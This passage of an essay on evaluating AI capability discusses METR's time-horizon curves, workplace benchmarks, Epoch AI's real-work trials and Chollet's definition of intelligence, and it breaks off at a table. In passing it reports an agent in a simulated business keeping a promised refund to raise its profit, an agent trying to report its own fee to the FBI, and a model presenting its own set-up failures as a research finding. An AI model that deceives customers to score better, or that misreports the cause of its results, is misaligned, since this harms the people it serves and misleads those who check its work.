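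Short questions are also bad at detecting small error rates. Suppose one machine gets 99.9% of single steps right and another gets 99%. On an exam of 100 single-step questions, their average scores would differ by less than one mark, and the weaker machine would get full marks more than a third of the time. On a job with 1,000 steps, where any error means failure, the stronger machine would succeed 37% of the time and the weaker one about once in 23,000 attempts. In most real jobs workers can correct their mistakes, but single-step questions don't test that ability either.

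### How METR measures task length

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure AI performance on longer work. It suggested that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, often had more trouble stringing many actions together than knowing how to do single steps. METR therefore began to score AI systems by the length of task they could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

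METR first hires skilled people to do each task and times them. They work mainly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have about five years of relevant experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The AI system then does the same task in several independent runs, and a program marks most of the results as a pass or a fail.

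The last step is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success to task length:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *P* is one half. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

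In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. If the 80% horizon was 70 minutes, the 50% horizon was 10.3 times as long, or 3.36 doublings. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so *β* is the natural logarithm of 4 divided by 3.36, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by about a third. A 40-hour task is 1.74 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, and the formula gives a 33% chance of success. METR uses the natural logarithm of task length instead of counting doublings, which makes *β* about 0.59 but describes the same curve.

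A September 2026 report gave two time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours and 70 minutes. Both match the earlier figures for Opus 4.6, so the report may have attached them to the wrong model. Later coverage of METR's work gives Astra a much longer horizon.

A system with a 12-hour horizon may work for much less than 12 hours, since agents, according to METR, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its chance of success can also be well above or below 50% on a particular 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

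### Why success falls slowly as tasks get longer

A simple model of long tasks gives every step the same small chance of a failure that ends the run. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 80% of runs complete 22 steps and half complete 69. The second length is about three times the first, and that ratio holds for any small chance of failure per step.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that each agent has a half-life, so that doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. He found that this fitted the results then available fairly well. The curve for Opus 4.6 is much flatter than this model predicts, since its 50% horizon is ten times its 80% horizon.

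| Time a person needs | METR-style curve for Opus 4.6 | Constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99.5% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 120 hours | 20% | 0.1% |

The curve may be flatter because newer agents catch and repair their own mistakes, so longer tasks reduce their success less than the simple model predicts. Ord noticed that people's success also fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict, and thought better error correction might be the reason. If agents have also learned to correct their errors, that would be real progress towards long-horizon planning, but there are more ordinary explanations for the curve.

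The first is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never repairs a mistake and follows the simple model exactly on each of two kinds of task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Averaged over both kinds, its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours, a ratio of nearly seven. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and the easy ones then keep the average success rate from falling quickly.

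METR's data contain a lot of variation of this sort. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. When a system attempted the same task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. They would have expected only about 60% if each run had been an independent draw from METR's curve.

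This result also changes how to interpret Ord's half-life. An agent may fail longer tasks more often because they offer more chances for a random slip, or because they are more likely to include something it cannot do. A second attempt would often succeed in the first case but would fail again in the second. Both processes can produce the same half-life across many tasks. The large number of unanimous results suggests that the second process is common, and it has little to do with losing track of a plan.

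The horizon estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had only improved, and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. The ratio between them fell from about ten to about four, not far above the three that Ord's model predicts.

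Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that correcting for these errors would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30% and raise their 80% horizons by around 20%. For Opus 4.6, that would reduce the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon to about six.

The ratio of ten is therefore poor evidence that agents have learned to recover from mistakes. A tester could measure recovery more directly by planting an error halfway through a long task and recording how often the agent finds and repairs it.

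### The update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's set had few tasks left that were too hard for the leading models. No task in the set took a person more than 30 hours, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and said that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

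METR published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set of tasks includes some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also has more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement, on which the models did worse.

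Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for Astra in September implies a doubling time of about four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

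METR's first results showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR released in January 2026 with more tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The rate depends partly on which models and tasks METR includes. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a work week to a work year of about 2,000 hours in 20 months.

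### Task lengths that nobody has timed

The longest tasks also have the least certain lengths. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For most of the others, a researcher estimated the length, sometimes with an expert's help. Relying on estimates is understandable, because having four people each attempt a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, and doing this for 30 such tasks would take more than two years of one person's full-time work.

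METR checked its estimates on tasks that people later completed, and found that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the estimates for the new tasks are no better, a task listed at 40 hours might take 10 hours or 160. METR expects most of the longest estimates to be too high, since some tasks rank among the longest only because the researcher overestimated them.

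The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis under many assumptions about human times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same.

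The same analysis found a bias in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so someone who gives up after ten hours has no effect on the task's estimated length. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look too short and progress on them would look too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

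### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies report much lower success rates on their own staff's work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November sequel with the same main title estimated how often OpenAI's coding agents completed research tasks without human help.

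| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They do not contradict the September announcement, because a system can complete some multi-day tasks and still fail at most tasks that take several hours. But they are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of METR's chart, under which a model with a work-week horizon should nearly always succeed at a three-hour task.

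Fitting METR's formula to the table gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The 80% figures are very rough because they extrapolate from just two groups of tasks to much shorter ones. The researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

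In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that data of this kind discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that the best models as of September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by METR's method. That is 133 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times as long as Google's, which implies in-house horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he instead uses estimates for the models that the companies were testing.

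The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and not a METR measurement. It also looks too high. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its curve is as flat as Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon is about four hours. Even with a constant failure rate, it would be only about 13 hours. Astra's 80% horizon would then be about 20 to 65 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is a smaller gap than Naam's largest figure but still very big.

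Comparing horizons at 80% success also exaggerates the effect of tasks that nobody could complete, a possibility Naam discusses among the objections to his argument. Suppose 15% of the requests that staff make are impossible or too vague to satisfy. An agent would then need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, the 94% horizon is a tenth of the 80% horizon, so the impossible requests alone would shorten the agent's measured 80% horizon by 90%, but its 50% horizon by less than half. A comparison at 50% is therefore fairer, and it still leaves a gap of about 18 times between roughly 2.2 hours at OpenAI and a work week at METR.

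Several differences between the two kinds of work could explain much of this. METR writes its tasks so that a stranger can understand them, and the people it times are new to each problem, which METR compares to being a new employee or a freelance contractor. A researcher who already knows the software might need two hours for a task that takes a newcomer eight, so an in-house estimate would make the task look a quarter as long.

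Benchmarks also mark work differently than a colleague would. METR's programs check whether a solution passes fixed tests, whereas a colleague also cares whether other people can read the code and build on it. METR found that success dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. OpenAI counts only tasks completed without human intervention, so an agent may get no credit for a task that needed one small correction.

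Naam is right that forecasts of AI's effect on research should not assume that a model with a one-week horizon can take over a week of ordinary staff work. His data are less useful as evidence about planning. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring a training run can take all day but require few decisions, so the agents may do well at it without being able to plan.

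His comparison also includes almost nothing from Anthropic, which has not published similar figures. If the company's models do better on its own staff's work, the gap could be narrower at Anthropic.

### Human time as a unit

The time horizon is easier to interpret than a percentage score. A manager may not know what 62% on a benchmark means, but can understand that a system usually completes one-hour tasks and usually fails at one-month tasks. The time horizon also has no maximum, so METR can keep extending the scale as long as it can find longer tasks.

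But difficulty for AI systems does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long it took people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes. Improving from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

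The leading models passed that stretch long ago, but there could be similar ones among the longer tasks. If tasks of 40 and 80 hours turn out to be equally hard for machines, a small improvement would double the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's original estimates. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to general ability at software tasks than to the length of task a system can complete.

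Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that represent the same amount at every point on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for warming. He concludes that the chart cannot establish that capability itself is growing exponentially. It can still show how fast the length of the tasks that systems complete in METR's set is doubling, which is useful to know.

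The time a task takes humans also predicts its difficulty for AI less well outside software. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so a one-week horizon in software implies little about horizons in law or event planning.

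Moravec's paradox applies here too. Adding a million numbers by hand would take a person months, and a computer does it in a fraction of a second. METR avoids such obvious cases by choosing tasks from software work, but its unit of measurement still depends on how quickly people think and type.

### Running a simulated business

A simulated business tests planning more directly, and its score is measured in money instead of human hours. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs built one in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Each task is easy, but the agent has to keep doing them for months of simulated time, and its past orders determine what it can sell.

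In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, while the one person who tried the simulation finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended below the $500 it started with. Some agents acted as if a delivery had arrived before it had, tried to restock the machine, and never recovered from the mistake. One treated the business as closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

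Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, which suggests that forgetting was not the main cause. The agents had trouble responding sensibly after something went wrong, and a travel puzzle cannot test that ability.

A second version lasts for a simulated year, and its suppliers are less honest. Gemini 3 Pro ended it with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the simulation was far from saturated at that point. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores reflect earlier progress.

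Profit does not measure planning alone either. An agent can make more money by bargaining harder, by doing arithmetic more accurately or by cheating its customers. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it, which raised its score. Luck also affects profit, and a tester who runs each simulated year only a few times cannot rule it out.

A better test of planning would change only how far ahead the agent has to look. In one version of the shop, stock would arrive immediately and the agent would learn each evening which products had sold. In another, the same stock would arrive after three weeks and the sales figures a month late. Bargaining, arithmetic and the number of simulated days would be the same in both. The agent could keep complete notes, so forgetting would not explain a poor result.

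Even a perfect planner would earn less in the second shop, because it would have to act on older information. The tester would therefore need to compare each agent's profit with the best a known strategy could achieve under the same delays. If an agent came close to that profit in the first shop but fell far short of it in the second, poor planning would be a likely explanation. METR could do something similar by comparing tasks that take people equally long but contain different numbers of linked decisions. Without such a comparison, a longer time horizon could come from better planning, wider knowledge or fewer careless mistakes.

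## Judgment, real work and learning on the job

In METR's software tasks, as in a chemistry exam, someone else decides what the AI has to do and how to judge whether it has done it. At work, experts often have to make both decisions themselves.

### What an answer key settles in advance

A test with an answer key favours verifiable tasks, whose results a tester can check quickly and automatically. These tasks can be extremely hard. For example, a computer can check a formal proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century. But someone has to choose the theorem, state it exactly and decide what counts as a proof before the machine starts.

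Compare this with an analyst at a chain of shoe shops whose manager asks why sales fell in March. Sales didn't actually fall, because two shops forgot to send in their figures, and a good analyst notices this and tells the manager. She might then suggest a more useful question, such as why customers return so many boots. If the company changes its sizing guide on her advice, it may be months before anyone knows whether she was right, and until then she has to judge from a few ambiguous numbers. By the following March she has also learned which shops tend to send their figures late.

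To turn this into a test question, an examiner supplies complete figures and asks which region's sales fell most. There is one right answer, and a program can mark it. The question tests whether a machine can handle data, but not whether it can choose a problem, notice that a request is mistaken, weigh results without quick feedback, or get better at the job over several weeks.

Testers can test for some of what benchmarks leave out. For example, they could omit two shops from the data and mark whether the model reports the gap. But once such questions become common, developers can train a model to look for missing data without making it better at noticing other kinds of mistakes.

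Training adds to the problem because the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are also the easiest to train on. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the results. It works less easily when nobody can define success exactly or confirm it soon, which Newsroom America notes is true of choosing a research direction. Benchmark scores are therefore likely to rise faster than performance at work in general. Naam calls this a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that benchmark designers often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier models rather than to match human performance.

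METR has begun to limit its claims accordingly. In November, METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". Much of its evidence came from a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which the result is a number. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

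### Benchmarks built from paid work

Several benchmarks try to close the gap by using work that people were paid to do. For GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs along with the finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals in the same occupation compared that product with a model's, without knowing which was which. In OpenAI's first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of these comparisons. If there were no ties, a model as good as the professionals would win half, so a score of 50% is close to parity and doesn't mean that the model can do half of each job.

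GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine economic sectors. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, has extended it with private tasks and publishes scores on both sets.

| Model | Original GDPval tasks | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

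All five models scored lower on the extension, perhaps just because its tasks are harder. But Fable 5 lost 13 points while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 27, and Fable 5 went from last place to first. This may be because some developers had trained their models on the public tasks or very similar ones. Mercor has a commercial reason to want people to doubt public tests, but one would expect this pattern if the doubts were justified.

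The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web design. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. With improved harnesses, Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

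Signal/Noise's *Show me the money* reports that clients had paid people about $140,000 for the 240 projects, an average of a little under $600 each. The rates therefore correspond to six projects for the first leader and 38 for Fable 5. These results predate the models of autumn 2026, which would probably do better.

Agents' Last Exam also draws on professional work, and anyone can submit new tasks, so the test can grow as agents improve. In June 2026 the strongest combination, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, passed 26.2% of the tasks, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). On the hardest tier, the average across all tested harnesses was only 2.6%. By September OpenAI was reporting 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which the AGI Society includes in its review. The two models may not have faced exactly the same tasks, but small changes to the set could hardly explain why the score more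 than doubled.

### Why two tests of work disagree

Opus 4.8 scored 84.5% on GDPval and 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's, so a stricter standard does not obviously explain the tenfold difference.

The type of product is a more likely reason. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation, which language models are good at producing and can easily reread. A freelance project might require a 3D model or an animated film, which an agent has to make with specialist software and may be unable to see or hear properly.

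The size of a task also affects the success rate. Suppose a project has 12 parts, an agent does each part acceptably 85% of the time, and the client rejects the whole project if any part is bad. If the failures are independent, the client accepts only about 14% of projects. An 85% success rate on single parts and a 14% success rate on whole projects could therefore reflect the same ability.

According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the work was below a professional standard in 45.6% of failures on the Remote Labor Index, and the agent delivered something incomplete or malformed in 35.7%. Either kind of failure could come from poor judgment or from trouble with the software.

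The benchmarks also differ in which jobs they include. The fields in GDPval and Agents' Last Exam were chosen by their share of the economy or from an official classification of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because AI affects some fields far more than others. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. It leaves out government and real estate.

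Their choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it would be a bad way to estimate how much of the economy's work machines can do. If a tester selects fields because AI is useful in them, a high average is weak evidence about performance in other fields. The 85% and 8% figures are both averages over tasks selected for a particular purpose, so neither is the share of human work that Opus 4.8 can do. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do the firm's work would learn more by trying it on that work.

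### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested AI on real work. In an earlier trial, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job, and AI failed every task. The group's *How close is AI to taking my job* argued for repeating such trials regularly, with people judging the results, because conventional benchmarks kept having the same limits.

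The group then collected tasks that its staff do regularly. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 of these tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Graders checked each result by hand against a rubric of what Epoch expects of human work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

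On November 17 Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

If the tasks were the same in both rounds, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a month and OpenAI's did not rise. The gap suggests two models can be equally good at answering benchmark questions and still differ a lot in how useful they are to a particular employer. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because with only 11 tasks, a lead of about 62 points on three would produce a 17-point gap even if the models tied on the other eight. And on GDPx, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software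 engineering.

Hong found that models in the research tasks reused existing ideas instead of coming up with new ones, settled for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes the other faults harder to fix, because a model that rates its first draft above an expert's finished version has no reason to revise it.

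Hong and colleagues describe an example from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first. The code ran and the percentage was presumably right, so an automatic check of either would have found nothing wrong.

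When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's house style, the model produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. One of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at inferring a pattern from examples or exercising judgment.

An AI output that scores 65% may not save 65% of the time a task takes, because the points may come from the easier items on the rubric and a person still has to find and fix every mistake. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. This is a demanding test, because editors also revise most drafts that people write. Epoch could measure how far the models are from ordinary staff by having graders score employees' first drafts on the same rubric, without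 knowing who or what wrote them.

Models have already passed the threshold on some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and the group now partly automates that step. In November, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, though not the level Epoch expects of an employee. Because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, the test's average understates how much of Epoch's work they can do. Humanity's Last Exam similarly made models look worse by discarding the questions they could answer.

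The business professor Ethan Mollick came to a similar view after using Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines there as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes that the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. He also points out that his definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

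### METR's tests of judgment

METR had seen similar weaknesses in its own tests. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize, choices that a task with an answer key normally doesn't require.

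By September METR was relying less on conventional scores. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied the model's results on 212 benchmarks. METR also questioned Anthropic about the model, interviewed a member of its staff, and ran a few tests of its own. In one of these, Sunlight, an agent has to carry out open-ended research and write a report.

Kinniment and colleagues then warned in the title of METR's November update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included two tests of judgment relevant to whether AI could automate AI research.

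One test asked models to design new evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something important, be hard for current models, and resist shortcuts. A program can't check most of these qualities, and it may take months of use to discover that an evaluation measures the wrong thing.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Both also report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements are compatible if the bar is lower than usefulness, so that a design can be barely acceptable without being worth adopting. On that reading, models have improved a lot in a year but have not yet produced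 an evaluation that METR wants.

Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench* describes a looser version of the task, in which models had to invent a benchmark that was solvable but that leading models would fail. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 struggled, even after further rounds in which they saw what had gone wrong. Testers can check both requirements by running the benchmark, but they can't check in the same way whether it measures anything worth knowing, so the results depend heavily on how success is defined. An older model succeeded where a newer one failed, which suggests that luck plays a large part when each model produces only a few designs.

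METR's other test asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5 used a dataset of this kind from a paper on rated conceptual arguments. The dataset is called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, and METR (2026) describes it as a conceptual reasoning dataset.

Philosophy has no answer key, so a test like this has to use people's ratings instead. If the right score for an argument is the one experts gave it, a model that judges better than the experts will lose marks for disagreeing with them, just as a worse model will. This is a minor problem while models make mistakes that most philosophers would recognize, but it will become serious if models improve, because the test could not distinguish an original insight from an error.

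METR has only a few tasks that test judgment, and no trend for them comparable to its time horizons. METR researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said much more work was needed to understand why.

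### Learning that lasts

The analyst in the shoe company was better at her job after a year because she had learned from doing it. Lasting learning is improvement that a system gains from its own experience and can still use in later tasks, when that experience is no longer in front of it. Remembering a client's name from one session to the next counts as lasting learning only if the system does something better as a result.

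Developers' progress in building better models can be mistaken for lasting learning by a single model. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This compares the best models at two different times, so it does not show that any one model got better by playing. A company that had kept using the earlier model might have seen no improvement.

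Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test this ability. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and a model that learned from its mistakes should do better in later games. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July "little evidence of AI learning from experience". The test covers only one board game, developers have since replaced the models tested, and luck in any one playthrough can hide a small improvement. The result is still more relevant than most benchmark results, because most benchmarks start each attempt afresh and so cannot detect this kind of learning.

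GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage in the AGI Score, which fits this result. But those scores are older and mostly measure recall, a narrower ability. A model could recall every game it had played and still repeat the same bad opening.

### Whether notes and tools are enough

Many developers would say that a model doesn't need to learn the way people do. An agent can save what it has learned in a file and read the file before the next task. Companies already depend on handbooks and records because employees forget things and leave. Notes also have an advantage over human memory, since thousands of copies of a model can read a lesson as soon as one of them has written it down.

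ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence for this view. The harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% worked by preserving the model's reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. The model itself was unchanged, so almost all of its failures had come from losing track of its earlier work. But those puzzles have fixed rules, and what a player learns in one is easy to state, such as which switch opens which door.

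EBR-bench is evidence on the other side, because models did not clearly improve from one game to the next. Using a model does not normally change its weights, so it can improve between games only by using a record of earlier ones. The result suggests that having a record is not enough. The model also has to work out which decision lost the game and write a lesson that will help in a different position. This takes the kind of judgment that models lacked in Epoch's and METR's tests, where they struggled to pick out key findings and prioritize information.

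The difficulty grows over time. If an agent writes 2,000 words of notes each working day, it will have about half a million after a year. That is too much to reread before every task, so the agent has to search its notes or shorten them. Either way, it must guess what will matter later, and anything it leaves out is effectively lost, even if the file still exists.

Some lessons are also hard to write down. Epoch's designer probably could not list every rule that makes a chart look right, and learned many of them by having drafts corrected. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the finished style, more than most notes would contain, and still produced a cluttered chart. A person might have done no better on the first day, but an employer would expect improvement by the end of the month. A fair test would give the model the same month of corrections, let it keep any notes it makes, and then ask both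 the person and the model for a new chart.

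## Speed of learning as the measure of intelligence

Giving a person and a model the same month of corrections would test how well each learns rather than how skilled each was at the start. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) goes further and defines intelligence as efficient learning.

Chollet argues that playing chess well is evidence of a person's general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other difficult things. The same reasoning fails for Deep Blue. He argues that its play displayed its programmers' intelligence, because they had put their own knowledge of chess into it.

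Developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet uses an imaginary table to show that skill gained from data may be little evidence of intelligence. The table stores situations along with a good response to each, and in a new situation it uses the response stored for the most similar one. If developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for any video game, the table can play as well as they like. More examples make it more skilful but no better at handling anything really new.

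OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

### Priors, experience and the difficulty of generalizing

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for three quantities. He measures all three by the length of computer programs, and defines the solution to a task as the shortest program that performs it well enough.

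- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it practises.
- **Experience** is the useful information that the system receives during practice and does not yet have, again as a share of the solution. Information that it fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing from two things put together: the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that would have handled the practice perfectly.

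Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 is also true, that rule fails, and the learner needed something that the simplest rule for its practice examples left out. If the simplest rule had kept working, the generalization difficulty would have been zero.

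The full formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p<sub>C</sub>* · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *GD* is generalization difficulty, *P* is priors and *E* is experience. The sum runs over every course of practice *C* that would bring the system to the required skill *θ*, weighted by its probability *p<sub>C</sub>*. The last term, *ω*, is the value someone places on the task. A system therefore scores highly if it starts with little relevant knowledge and needs little practice to master valuable tasks that demand a lot of generalization.

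Suppose three programs all win 80% of their games at a new card game, and the shortest program that can do this is 1,000 bits long. Two of them are learners that start with 200 of those bits, and each practice game offers eight more. The fast learner absorbs everything and reaches 80% after 100 games. The slow learner absorbs about a hundredth of what it sees and needs 10,000 games, which offer about 80,000 useful bits in all. An engineer built the whole strategy into the third program. If generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both learners, the main fraction in the formula has the following values.

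| Program | Practice games | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
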